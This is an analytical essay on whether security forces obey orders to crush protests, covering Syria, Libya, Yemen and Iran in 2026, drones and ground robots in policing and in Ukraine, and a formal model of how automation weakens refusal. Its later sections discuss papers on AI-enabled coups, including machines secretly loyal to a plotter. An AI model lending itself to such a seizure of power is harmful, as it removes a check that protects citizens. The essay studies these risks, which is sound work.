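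In Syria the Assad family had given sensitive commands to relatives, fellow Alawites (a religious minority) and people from its home region. Most conscripts were Sunni, like most of the protesters. Middle-ranking officers had a further reason to stay. Many lived in military housing around Damascus, and according to research that Chin and colleagues cite, they saw few prospects outside the army. Most officers stayed, but thousands of ordinary soldiers deserted.

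Gaddafi had kept Libya's regular army weak and given the best equipment to brigades under his sons. Members of his clan dominated the air force and the army's senior ranks and reportedly stayed loyal because they had the most to lose, although two air force colonels flew to Malta rather than bomb Benghazi. The neglected units in the east changed sides within days. In Yemen, President Saleh's son Ahmed commanded the Republican Guard and a nephew ran the Central Security Forces. Both forces stayed loyal to Saleh, but the sidelined General al-Ahmar took his armoured division over to the protesters.

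Chin and colleagues attribute such splits to the favouritism itself. When a ruler uses money and posts to bind one unit to him, the other units have less reason to defend him and can hope for better terms from his opponents. Bahrain avoided this largely because it had excluded the Shia from almost the whole army, not just from the top. Few rulers could do the same. Bahrain is a small, wealthy island with an army of around 8,000, while Syria's army had more than 200,000 and needed conscripts from the majority.

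The loyal units prevented a quick collapse in all four countries, but Gaddafi and Saleh were out of office within a year. Saleh's ties to his guard outlasted his presidency. Units still loyal to him helped the Houthi rebels, his former enemies, seize Yemen's capital in 2014, and the Houthis killed him in 2017.

Assad's forces held out for thirteen years, with help from Iran, the Lebanese movement Hezbollah and, from 2015, Russian aircraft. When rebels advanced in late 2024, these allies could offer little. Assad raised career soldiers' pay by half on 4 December, but his army dissolved anyway, and he fled to Moscow on 8 December.

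### Iran in January 2026

Iran's leaders used nearly every method in the first table. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) exists alongside the regular army, owns a business empire and commands the Basij, a large volunteer militia. Its men had killed protesters before, so many of them had reason to fear a new government.

Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began on 28 December 2025 and turned into demands for the end of the regime. On the evening of 8 January, with enormous crowds in the streets, the government cut off the internet. UN News' *Fact-finding mission urges Iran to end protest violence and restore internet* (2026) reported that a UN mission had received credible accounts of orders for a "decisive" crackdown without restraint.

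Witnesses from smaller cities told the Center for Human Rights in Iran that the IRGC and the Basij did most of the killing on 8 and 9 January, and that the orders to shoot to kill came between 8 and 9 p.m. on the 8th (*Unreported Atrocities*, 2026). Amnesty International used verified videos and witness accounts to identify police and plainclothes agents among those who fired as well, according to a Persian-language Radio Farda article reposted by Gooya News (*سازمان حقوق بشر ایران فهرست بیش از ۴۲۰۰ کشتهٔ اعتراضات دی‌ماه*, 2026).

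The regular army guarded sensitive sites, which freed the IRGC to face the crowds, according to Ynetnews' *Cracks behind the uniforms*. The leadership therefore did not have to test whether its conscripts would shoot. Anonymous officials told The Telegraph that Khamenei kept in closer touch with the IRGC than with the army or police because he saw almost no risk that it would defect, according to Long War Journal's *Tehran regime fears defections as Iran’s nationwide movement defies containment*.

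Even so, on 9 January the IRGC's intelligence organization publicly threatened its own side with "trial and decisive action" for desertion or disobedience. The passage was later deleted, and Long War Journal suggests that the authorities feared causing panic. Men who hear such a threat learn that refusing is dangerous, but also that their superiors think others might refuse. The threat is evidence that leaders were worried, not that anyone had disobeyed. Ynetnews also carries unconfirmed reports that commanders received secret directives with similar threats.

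Evidence that individuals refused to serve is limited. An IRGC member said through an intermediary that he had stopped reporting for work, citing depression, and that some of his relatives were among the wounded or missing. The article reporting his account dates his absence from "Thursday, Jan. 18", but 18 January was a Sunday. The writer may have confused it with the 18th of the Persian month of Dey, which was Thursday 8 January, the night the mass killing began. A Tehran police officer said that many of his colleagues were close to breakdown despite a bonus worth about $25. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, had claimed that 50,000 members of the forces had pledged loyalty to him, but no unit is known to have changed sides.

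The blackout limits what anyone can conclude from this, because it would have hidden refusals from outsiders. According to testimony in Asharq Al-Awsat's *أكثر من 4200 قتيل في قمع احتجاجات يناير بإيران*, many people who went out on 9 January did not know how many had died the night before. The blackout probably also kept militiamen in one city from learning that men in another had gone home.

### How many people died in Iran

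Estimates of the death toll differ more than tenfold. The government announced 3,117 deaths, and Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) immediately challenged that figure, since the organization had already documented 3,428. In September the Norway-based organization published the names of more than 4,200 victims. HRANA, a US-based agency, had confirmed 7,015 deaths by 15 February. It checks each death through activists inside Iran, according to *At least 6,126 killed in Iran protest crackdown, activists say* (2026), an Associated Press report published by TRT World. The AP could not confirm the toll itself. The largest figures in the table come from *Iran protest death toll exposed* (Vilches Arguello, 2026).

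| Deaths | Who gives the figure | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| 3,117 | Iranian government | An official list that omits at least 47 names found in local lists or state media |
| More than 4,200 | Iran Human Rights | Named victims; meant as a minimum |
| 7,015 | HRANA | Individually checked; includes 214 members of the security forces |
| More than 30,000 | Various reports | Unverified |
| More than 40,000 | President Donald Trump | Unverified |

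The two independent counts are compatible, because a group that requires full identification will list fewer people. HRANA also had 11,744 cases under review, but it would be wrong to add them to the confirmed deaths. At the end of January, the Center for Human Rights in Iran reported 6,479 confirmed deaths and 17,091 cases under review. If those figures came from the same count as HRANA's, over 5,000 cases left the review in two weeks while confirmed deaths rose by only about 500. Mai Sato, the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, said that neither the official toll nor the estimates in the tens of thousands could be verified, according to Iran International (2026).

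Later investigations have made the general picture much more certain. Of the victims on the September list whose date of death is known, 3,356, or 91 per cent, died on 8 and 9 January. In September the UN mission concluded that the crackdown involved crimes against humanity. It found that security forces had killed people in all 31 provinces and fired assault rifles into crowds from rooftops, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). The mission had interviewed 73 people and examined videos, medical records and satellite images. It gave no death toll of its own but had "strong grounds to believe" that the true toll was significantly higher than the government's, according to Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2026).

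Killing on this scale, in so many places within two days, required thousands of men to obey. Which method made them obey is much less clear. Belief may have mattered as well as self-interest, since clerics told mid-level IRGC men that the protesters were enemies of God.

### Troops without ties to the crowd

Of all human enforcers, outsider troops come closest to having no ties to the people they face, and they usually shot when ordered to. Bahrain's foreign recruits stayed loyal, as did the Kyongsang troops in Kwangju, South Korea, in 1980. In Paris on 10 August 1792, after many French national guards had joined the crowd, Louis XVI's Swiss Guards defended the Tuileries palace, and hundreds of them died.

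Other cases are weaker evidence than they seem. The Saudi soldiers in Bahrain mainly guarded important sites, so nobody tested whether they would fire on protesters. In Libya, foreigners did fight for Gaddafi, but Amnesty International found that rebels had mistaken many black migrant workers for mercenaries. Long War Journal claims that Iran deployed more than 800 fighters from Hezbollah and Iraqi militias in January 2026. The writer works for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute hostile to the Iranian government. Even if the claim is true, these fighters were few compared with the IRGC, which Ynetnews puts at about 290,000.

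Troops from outside a country can also form ties with its people. Soviet troops had been stationed in Hungary for years when the uprising began in October 1956. On 25 October, some tank crews in Budapest fraternized with demonstrators and let them ride on the tanks to parliament. Moscow sent in many fresh divisions on 4 November, and they crushed the revolt.

Soldiers recruited from outside the population can turn on the ruler even if they have no sympathy for the crowd. In the ninth century the Abbasid caliphs, who ruled from what is now Iraq, built a guard of Turkish slave soldiers with no family or tribal links to the population. The caliphs housed them in a new capital, Samarra, away from the people of Baghdad. In 861 members of the guard murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil, and over the next nine years the soldiers deposed or killed three of his four successors.

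## How much of repression machines do today

A ruler who cannot fully trust relatives, foreigners or slave soldiers might prefer enforcers with no ties to anyone. Machines have no ties, but so far they do only part of the work of repression, which involves at least seven tasks: identifying opponents, tracking them, deterring people from gathering, dispersing crowds, arresting people, guarding prisoners and killing.

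Machines also differ in how autonomous they are. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, calls a weapon "in the loop" if it does nothing until a person acts. An "on-the-loop" weapon makes some decisions while a person supervises and can step in. An "out-of-the-loop" weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once switched on. The boundaries are blurred, since a person can still switch off a sentry gun that attacks by itself. People flew nearly all the armed machines that police are known to have used on crowds.

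### Identifying and tracking opponents

The best evidence that machines help to suppress unrest is a few years old and comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China. It uses 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, and 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition firms and police or other public-security agencies. The study compares unrest and purchases across prefectures, the level of government below the province. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

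Police buy this software after unrest, so places with more unrest tend to have more of it even if it works. To get around this problem, the researchers used the weather, which police purchases do not affect. Rain, thunder and wind affect whether people come out, especially on days with unrest elsewhere in the country. Weather that usually goes with unrest produced less of it where police already had more software. One standard deviation more software cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a larger combined stock of software and cameras cut it by at least half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did software that banks, hospitals and schools had bought.

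The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. With all the study's controls, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to slightly more than half. About three in four of the events were demands or threats, such as threatened boycotts, and none brought the government close to falling. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on this technology.

They also looked at whether the software replaces policemen. A year after buying it, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of their recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. That suggests the software does some of the work of patrol officers and creates work for people who study its output. But the figures cover new recruits, so they do not show that any police force shrank. Surveillance may save more manpower indirectly, if it keeps protests small enough for one riot squad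 to handle.

Iran has used surveillance more to direct its enforcers than to replace them. The UN fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities were using drones and facial recognition to enforce the compulsory headscarf. Police and approved volunteers could also use a phone app to report cars carrying unveiled women. The system texted a warning to the car's owner, but the police still did the impounding.

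Police in democracies use some of the same equipment. Los Angeles police launched drones at least 31 times over a protest against immigration raids on 31 January 2026, and 32 times over a rally against President Trump on 28 March, according to flight records described in IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests* (2026). The records show where the drones flew, but not whether anyone used the pictures to identify or arrest a protester. Skydio, the manufacturer, says its drone can identify a person from more than 2,500 feet away, and its chief executive has shown two operators controlling eight drones at once. If police could match this performance in daily use, each operator could watch four places, but officers would still have to go there to arrest anyone.

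### Deterring and dispersing crowds

Surveillance deters protesters mainly by making it likely that police will arrest them later. It therefore depends on officers who are willing to make those arrests, even if none of them are at the protest.

Security forces have also used drones against crowds. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from them on protesters at the Gaza border fence in 2018, and police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to protesting farmers in February 2024. Police in nearby Chandigarh adopted the tactic on 15 August 2026, when marchers, some with swords, tried to break through barricades into the city. Hindustan Times' *Faced with swords, Chandigarh police use drones to drop tear gas shells* describes how an officer pulls the pin on a grenade, which a clamp on the drone holds until an operator, standing at a distance with a clear view, releases it. The grenade bursts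 about four seconds later. The drones protected some officers from the crowd, but the police still needed others at their three layers of barricades. They threw most of the 100 tear-gas shells they used that day by hand, and stones injured at least eight officers.

Evidence from Albania is less certain. On 28 November 2026, after about six months of protests, thousands of people in Tirana demanded that Prime Minister Edi Rama resign. Videos appear to show police drones dropping tear gas into the crowd, although UNN's *In Albania, security forces used drones to drop tear gas grenades* (2026) noted that no official had confirmed it. Protesters brought down at least one drone and smashed it in the street, according to Kosmo's *Polizei setzt Tränengas-Drohnen ein* (2026). The police also used water cannon and rubber bullets, so we can't tell how much the drones contributed.

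Police ground robots have done less. New York's police tested a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023, with an officer beside it, and withdrew it within months. In late 2024, a ball-shaped robot patrolled with police in the Chinese city of Wenzhou. Its maker advertised that it could fire nets and tear gas, but there seems to be no record of it using either on a crowd.

### Arresting, guarding and killing

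No machine is known to have arrested a protester by itself. An arrest means seizing a particular person who may struggle, searching him and taking him away, usually without killing him. Guarding prisoners is partly automated, since cameras and remotely controlled doors let one guard oversee many cells. But people still bring food, search prisoners, treat the sick and break up fights.

Killing is easier for machines. In July 2016, police in Dallas used a remotely controlled robot carrying an explosive to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. In Haiti, a government task force began attacking armed gangs with explosive drones in March 2025. The strikes killed hundreds of people that year, including several children in one attack in September. In both countries people chose the targets, who were armed men rather than protesters, but the attacks show that a government can already kill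 from a distance in its own cities.

### How far robots have replaced soldiers in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has gone further than any police force in using machines in place of men. In the summer of 2025, two Russian soldiers surrendered to ground robots and drones piloted from miles away. The Ukrainian commander, Mykola Zinkevych, called it the first time that robots had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) considers his claim hard to corroborate. Ukrainian officers said that a robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days later that year. *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) adds that it went for maintenance and reloading every 48 hours.

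Most ground robots carry supplies. Ukraine's completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, and the vast majority were simple deliveries, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Units have a reason to log every trip because they earn points for each successful mission, which they can spend on equipment. President Volodymyr Zelensky counted an earlier 22,000 missions as 22,000 lives saved, which assumes that each trip would otherwise have killed someone.

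| Measure | Figure | What kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One brigade's frontline supplies moved by ground drones | 70% | A colonel's statement |
| Medical evacuations done by ground robots | Up to 0.3% | A report citing soldiers |
| Frontline troops that one corps wants to replace by the end of 2026 | About a third | A target |
| Robots that Ukraine planned to field in 2026 | More than 50,000 | A plan |
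| Robots a year that it would take to replace most frontline positions | 150,000 to 200,000 | An estimate from a robotics company |

The first figure comes from Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* and the last two from Asia Times. If both sources are right, Ukraine planned to field between a quarter and a third of the robots it would need. The corps commander, Andrii Biletskyi, also said that infantry now does only about a tenth of the tasks it did before drones became common. Mint's *Unmanned frontline*, which reports this, adds that robots still move too poorly, and factories make too few of them, to replace human troops entirely.

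Robots also need people. A Ukrainian captain quoted in Verkkouutiset's *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää* said in 2025 that each vehicle needed a crew, and that his side had so far reduced risk but not the number of personnel. That may be changing slowly. In November 2026 soldiers claimed a first combat mission by a robot that drove nearly 20 kilometres without an operator's intervention, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). But they had scanned the route with a laser beforehand, and the robot found its own way but did not choose whom to shoot. It is harder to tell how many flying drones choose their own targets because, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), public information does not always establish what part people played in a particular attack.

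### From a trench to a city

A robot with a machine gun can hold a trench because almost anyone who approaches is an enemy. Most people in a city are not enemies, even during an uprising, and the ruler needs the bakers, nurses and power-station workers among them to go back to work. His forces have to let ambulances through, tell organisers from passers-by and keep prisoners alive. The battle reports from Ukraine contain almost nothing about such work. The closest case is the surrender of the two Russians, but they were soldiers following instructions to survive, and a crowd of thousands may not cooperate.

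Robert Tollast, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, much as tanks do without infantry. Similarly, gangs in Haiti still controlled most of the capital at the end of 2025, after nine months of drone strikes, because the government had too few men to occupy the streets.

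In some ways a city would be easier for machines than the front in Ukraine. Protesters rarely have jammers or anti-aircraft guns, roads are smooth, and a repair shop may be a few streets away. A ruler willing to kill at random also has less need to tell people apart. The men who fired from rooftops in Iran in January 2026 did not need to know whom they were hitting, and armed drones could probably kill in much the same way today. The war in Ukraine is therefore good evidence that machines could empty a square by killing, but not that they could govern the city afterward. Killing can also bring out more people than it drives away, as Nepal's government found in September 2025.

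### Rules on domestic use

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a clinic at Harvard Law School, covers autonomous weapons in policing as well as war. Under international human rights law, police may use force only when necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. The report argues that a machine could not meet these conditions because it would misread a frightened person's behaviour, could not weigh how much force a threat warrants and could not persuade anyone to calm down. The report adds that such weapons would struggle to tell peaceful protesters from violent ones, and that fear of them could keep people from protesting at all.

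These arguments rest on how autonomous weapons are expected to be used, since the report does not document one firing on a protest. They are also more convincing as an argument that such weapons could not be used lawfully than as a forecast of what rulers will do. A ruler who wants to frighten everyone does not need a weapon that can recognise a peaceful protester, and he may want the fear that Human Rights Watch warns about.

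International talks on autonomous weapons have mostly left policing out. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members gave experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons "can be prohibited under international humanitarian law", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

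That law governs armed conflict, and putting down a protest is normally a police matter. A 2001 amendment to the convention states that it does not apply to riots and similar disturbances. New protocols can set a different scope, so the experts could include policing if governments agreed. Otherwise, a ban could keep an autonomous weapon off the battlefield while no treaty specifically prohibited a government from using the same weapon on its own citizens. Tear gas is a precedent, since the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids it as a method of warfare but allows it for domestic riot control.

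Human rights law still applies at home. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said states should not operate autonomous weapons in war or peace unless their use respects the right to life. Human Rights Watch wants a new treaty that explicitly covers policing and bans autonomous weapons that target people. Even that ban would probably not cover Chandigarh's drone, because an officer decided when to drop each grenade.

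### Where a ruler still needs people

The table gives a rough estimate for a well-equipped government in late 2026. It is a judgement from the cases above, not a measurement.

| Task | What machines do | Need for enforcers on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Identify opponents | Much of it, where there are cameras and good records | Low, though people check the results |
| Track them | Help a great deal | Low to moderate |
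| Deter gatherings | Help, by making later arrest more likely | Moderate |
| Disperse a crowd | Help a little, with gas and loudspeakers | High |
| Arrest | Almost nothing beyond finding the person | Nearly complete |
| Guard prisoners | Help with watching | High |
| Kill | Can do it by remote control | Low for the killing, high for holding the area afterwards |

The automated share of a ruler's coercive capacity is the part that comes from machines carrying out orders with no enforcer present. For physical force against a crowd, that share is probably below a tenth, even where police have automated the most. Remotely piloted drones count as automated under this definition, although their pilots can still refuse to fly them.

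The police plan for Leipzig on 9 October 1989 included 8,000 men, dyed water to mark people who got away, and space for 760 prisoners. Today, cameras could identify the people who got away, and drones could drop tear gas. But if each arrest occupied two men for the evening, 760 arrests would still take 1,520 men, nearly a fifth of the force, and others would have to block the road and guard the prisoners.

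Cameras would also let the police put off the arrests. If they could identify the same 760 people from recordings and arrest them at home over the next month, they would need to make about 25 arrests a day. Fifty men working in pairs could do that even if each pair made only one arrest a day, and the ruler could choose the fifty he trusted most. Surveillance may therefore reduce the number of men a ruler needs by more than any robot now in service. But this works only if the crowd goes home, and in an endgame the crowd stays and the ruler may not have another month.

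## Which causes of refusal would disappear with machine enforcers

Suppose a ruler had machines that could do any task of repression and always did exactly what he ordered. No ruler has such machines today, and future ones may not always obey, because software fails and outsiders can take control of it. Assuming perfect obedience still makes it possible to consider what a ruler gains by no longer depending on people's willingness to shoot, separately from how well the machines work.

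Armies would probably try to buy machines that don't refuse orders. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* calls weapons that refuse orders a "non-starter" because armies want machines that extend their will. Most of the debate about autonomous weapons has concerned war, but Duck of Minerva's *autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), an international relations blog post, was an early discussion of how authoritarian rulers might use them at home.

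### Two arguments that machines would remove a check on rulers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government cannot antagonize its security forces too much, or badly harm the part of the population they come from, because the forces could then overthrow it or let others do so. Security organisations and their individual members can also refuse particular orders. Kulveit and colleagues think automation would weaken both restraints, and that better surveillance might let a state stop unrest before it put any real pressure on the government.

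They offer no new data for this claim. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them, and they compare a state run with AI to a "rentier state", which depends less on its people because it lives on oil or similar income. The comparison supports only part of their claim. Iran in 1978 and Libya in 2011 were both oil states, and both rulers fell. Oil money meant they did not depend on taxpayers, but they still needed soldiers and, in Iran, oil workers.

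Kulveit and colleagues worry less about a dictator seizing power than about governments automating until even politicians lose control of important decisions. In their scenario, governments automate to keep up with rivals, save money and gain more control over their own officials. AI systems appeal to governments because, "if successfully controlled", they do not build their own power bases or challenge authority. That condition is close to the assumption of perfect obedience.

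*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines deliberate seizures of power by heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts and can control robots that fully replace soldiers, which it says is far beyond what existed at the time of writing. Even dictators now rely on other people, which spreads power through society, but a leader with machines "singularly loyal" to him could do without those people. The paper argues that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has always been a crucial check on power, and that a head of state could stage a coup much more easily without it.

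They do not expect machines to be loyal to a leader by default. They expect there to be pressure for military AI to follow the law, but think a determined head of state could overcome that pressure, especially in a war scare. In one of their invented scenarios, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority.

Their evidence comes from past coups and forecasts of AI progress. They cite research showing that soldiers often refuse to help in coups, and list coups that needed very few men, such as those in Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 troops removed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten soldiers carried out a coup in 1981. This is reasonable evidence that refusal has mattered and that a small force can be enough, but it cannot show how a largely automated army would behave, since none exists.

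Staging a coup also differs from surviving a mass protest. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said a coup could succeed with only 10 per cent of the machines secretly loyal to the plotter, if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A ruler facing mass protest also has to deal with the crowd, and may need most of his forces to do so. The two papers are therefore more persuasive about why refusal matters than about how much automation would make it irrelevant to such a ruler.

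### The verdict on each cause

Perfectly obedient machines would affect each cause of refusal differently.

| Cause of refusal | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moral objection to killing | Passes to fewer people | Machines have no scruples, but the people who direct them may |
| Ties to the crowd | Mostly disappears | The ruler can choose the few people he still needs from outside the crowd |
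| Fatigue and fear of the crowd | Disappears | Machines feel neither, and the people directing them can work in shifts from a safe place |
| Grievances over pay | Passes to fewer people | A small staff is easier to pay well |
| Fear of trial | Passes to fewer people | A court can still try those who gave the orders |
| Doubt about what other enforcers will do | Remains until machines supply the required share | Until then the ruler still needs some human enforcers |
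| Enforcers' bargaining power | Passes to fewer people | Whoever controls the machines can threaten the ruler with them |
| The ruler's doubt before giving an order | Partly remains | He knows the machines will obey, but not whether killing will work |

Distance from the victims would probably weaken the moral objections of the people who direct the machines, as it did among Milgram's volunteers. It would not always remove these objections, since pilots in Manila and Benghazi refused to attack crowds from the air. But the ruler would need far fewer willing people than the thousands who carried out the killings in Iran in January 2026.

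Replacing soldiers with machines would also prevent some killing that nobody ordered. Heller (2023) argues that biases, negative emotions and physical limits badly distort soldiers' decisions in combat, and that autonomous weapons will eventually follow the laws of war better than people do. Dawes (2022), in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, reports a similar claim by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, that such weapons would not get angry or scared or seek revenge. These arguments are about war, but they also apply to what Randall Collins called "forward panic", in which frightened men attack a crowd that has started to run. Rulers would have less reason to fear that their forces might start a massacre by accident, but they could also order one without worrying that their men might stop halfway.

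Ties to the crowd would matter less, mainly because the regime would need fewer people to enforce its orders. Syria's rulers needed Sunni conscripts to fill an army of more than 200,000. If 5,000 people could have run an automated force of the same strength, the rulers could have chosen all of them from loyal families. The government would then also have had less reason to avoid harming the rest of the population. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken this restraint.

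Machines can still stop working when they run out of power or ammunition or need maintenance. To a protester, the immediate effect is much the same as when a policeman goes home. But an exhausted policeman who leaves his post may encourage his colleagues to follow him, while a machine that stops working does not affect whether the others obey.

A ruler could manage pay more easily if fewer people did the work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI has greatly reduced the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. If 10,000 people shared the wages of 100,000, each could earn ten times as much, though the ruler would also have to pay for the machines. High pay would still lose much of its value once they expected the ruler to fall.

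Fear of trial makes some enforcers refuse to shoot and others fight on. Replacing the rank and file with machines would remove both effects at that level, but the remaining commanders might fear trial more, because responsibility would be easier to trace. When a thousand soldiers fire into a crowd, each can claim that someone else killed the victims, but only a few people could have ordered machines to fire.

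Those commanders would also have a better reason to stay loyal. The general in the earlier example would defend the ruler only if the chance of survival was above 60 per cent. If machines raised that chance from 50 to 80 per cent, he would defend the ruler instead of abandoning him, even though his pay and conscience had not changed.

Bargaining power is more likely to move to whoever can redirect the machines than to disappear. In the earlier example based on Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the ruler had to pay more for an army's loyalty when the army had a better chance of seizing power, and a 30 per cent chance meant a payment of 3. If machines guard the palace and reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the payment falls to 0.5. But a small group that could redirect the machines might have a 60 per cent chance, and the ruler would have to pay it 6. The total payment for loyalty could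 therefore rise even though the ruler had to satisfy fewer people.

The ruler's own doubts may be the most important item in the table, because fear of refusal may have stopped many rulers from ordering their forces to shoot. In the earlier example of 100 rulers facing protests, 60 ordered an attack and were obeyed. If all 100 had obedient machines and no other reason for restraint, attacks on crowds would rise from 60 to 100, and 30 of the additional 40 would come from rulers who had previously given no order.

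Obedient machines would not remove rulers' other reasons for restraint, such as sanctions and moral norms. A ruler may also fear that killing protesters will enlarge the crowd, as it did in Nepal in September 2025. East Germany's leaders had several of these reasons in October 1989, so it is impossible to know whether they would have sent machines against the marchers in Leipzig.

### How much automation is enough

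A ruler would not have to automate his whole force to make refusal ineffective. Machines supply the automated share, a, of his coercive capacity, and human enforcers supply the rest, 1 − a. If all the machines work, the human enforcers have to supply only q − a, where q is the required share. The share of them who must obey is therefore

(q − a) / (1 − a).

This holds while a is smaller than q. Once a reaches q, the ruler doesn't need any of them to obey.

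If q is 0.6, a ruler with no machines needs 60 per cent of his human enforcers to obey. He needs 50 per cent if machines supply a fifth of his capacity, and 20 per cent if they supply half. Once machines supply 60 per cent, he needs none, so refusal loses its power even though humans still supply the other 40 per cent.

Early automation lowers this requirement only slowly. Raising a from 0 to 0.1 reduces the share of human enforcers who must obey from 60 to about 56 per cent, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces that share from 20 per cent to zero. A country could automate for years with little visible effect on its soldiers' importance, then quite quickly reach the point where they no longer matter.

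But even a few machines can change the outcome of a close contest. In the earlier example with 100 human units, bad news reduced the number that would obey to 55, and the crackdown failed because the ruler needed 60.

If the ruler replaces 20 of the 100 units with machines, drawn proportionally from those that would obey and those that would refuse, 44 of the remaining 80 human units obey given the same news. With the 20 machine units, he has 64, and the crackdown succeeds. Machines supplying about a ninth of his capacity would have been enough. That share is low because he was only five units short without machines, and it would be higher in a force with more reluctant men.

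### Why the remaining enforcers would obey more readily

In that calculation, the human enforcers did not account for the machines. In practice they would know that the ruler had machines, so they would expect repression to succeed more often.

Suppose an enforcer has no idea how many of his colleagues will obey. He considers every share, from none of them to all of them, equally likely. With no machines and q at 0.6, he thinks the crackdown has a 40 per cent chance of success, because it fails whenever fewer than 60 per cent obey. With machines, his estimate is

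p = 1 − (q − a) / (1 − a) = (1 − q) / (1 − a).

In the worked example, a person with no moral objection needs a 0.5 chance of success before he obeys, and a person with a moral cost of 2 needs a 0.7 chance. A person with a moral cost of 6 always refuses. The table applies these thresholds with q at 0.6.

| Automated share (a) | Human enforcers who must obey | Estimated chance of success (p) | Who obeys |
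|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.4 | Nobody |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.5 | Those with no objection |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.8 | Those with no objection or a moral cost of 2 |
| 0.6 | None | 1 | Those with no objection or a moral cost of 2 |

The same people, with the same consciences, rewards and punishments, all refuse in the first row, but most of them obey in the third. With machines, the ruler therefore needs fewer human enforcers, and more of them obey. Those with a moral cost of 6 still refuse when a is 0.6, but they now suffer the penalty without affecting the result.

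Human enforcers could still defeat a ruler who gets half his capacity from machines, but more than 80 per cent of them would have to refuse. Most would do so only if they expected nearly everyone else to refuse too, and news of one mutinous regiment would probably not persuade them of that. The same news might be enough in an all-human force, where the crackdown would stop if just over 40 per cent refused.

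The ruler gains even more if he adds machines without dismissing anyone. Suppose he keeps his 100 human units and buys machines equal to another 25. If he needs 60 units for the crackdown, only 35 of the human units have to obey. If he had instead replaced 20 of them with machines, he would need 40 of the remaining 80 to obey.

### Where the formula can mislead

The share of enforcement capacity that a crackdown requires, q, rises with the size of the crowd. The police in Leipzig planned for up to 50,000 marchers on 9 October 1989, and more than 70,000 came. Suppose the plan needed 60 per cent of the available capacity against 50,000 people, and that the requirement grows in proportion to the crowd. For 70,000 people, q would be 0.84. If machines supplied half of the capacity, the share of human enforcers who must obey would rise from 20 to 68 per cent. For 100,000 people, q would be 1.2,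 and the crackdown would fail even if everyone obeyed.

Automation might make the crowds larger. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will leave authoritarian states less secure, because they will be unable to control autonomous systems and because more of their citizens will be redundant and disaffected. Assuming that the machines obey perfectly removes the first problem, but more citizens could still become disaffected. Soldiers replaced by machines would be especially dangerous opponents because they know how to fight. However, this is a longer-term prediction that has not yet been tested in any country.

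On the other hand, a ruler can lower q by using more violence. Moving 70,000 people off a road with truncheons takes far more men than making them run by shooting into the front rows. A ruler whose machines were good at killing but bad at other tasks would therefore have more reason to choose killing.

More basically, the formula wrongly treats all coercive capacity as interchangeable. Suppose repression requires killing and arrests in equal measure, and machines can do nine-tenths of the killing but none of the arresting. The average automated share is then 0.45, and with q at 0.6, the formula implies that the ruler needs only about 27 per cent of his human enforcers. But if he must carry out 60 per cent of the planned arrests, he still needs 60 per cent of the officers who make them. The earlier comparison of Ukraine's trenches with a city suggested that the tasks machines cannot do may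 be the ones that decide whether he keeps control. A proper calculation would use separate values of a and q for each task, and the ruler would have to meet the requirement for every essential task.

The formula also assumes that people who refuse simply go home. If they change sides and fight, as some soldiers did in Khartoum in 2019, the ruler loses their help and has to overcome their resistance as well. Suppose each unit that changes sides cancels out one loyal unit of the same size. If h is the share of human enforcers who obey and all the others change sides, the ruler wins when

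a + h(1 − a) − (1 − h)(1 − a) ≥ q.

Solving this for h gives the figures in the last column of the next table, again with q at 0.6.

| Automated share (a) | Who must obey if refusers go home | Who must obey if refusers fight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% |
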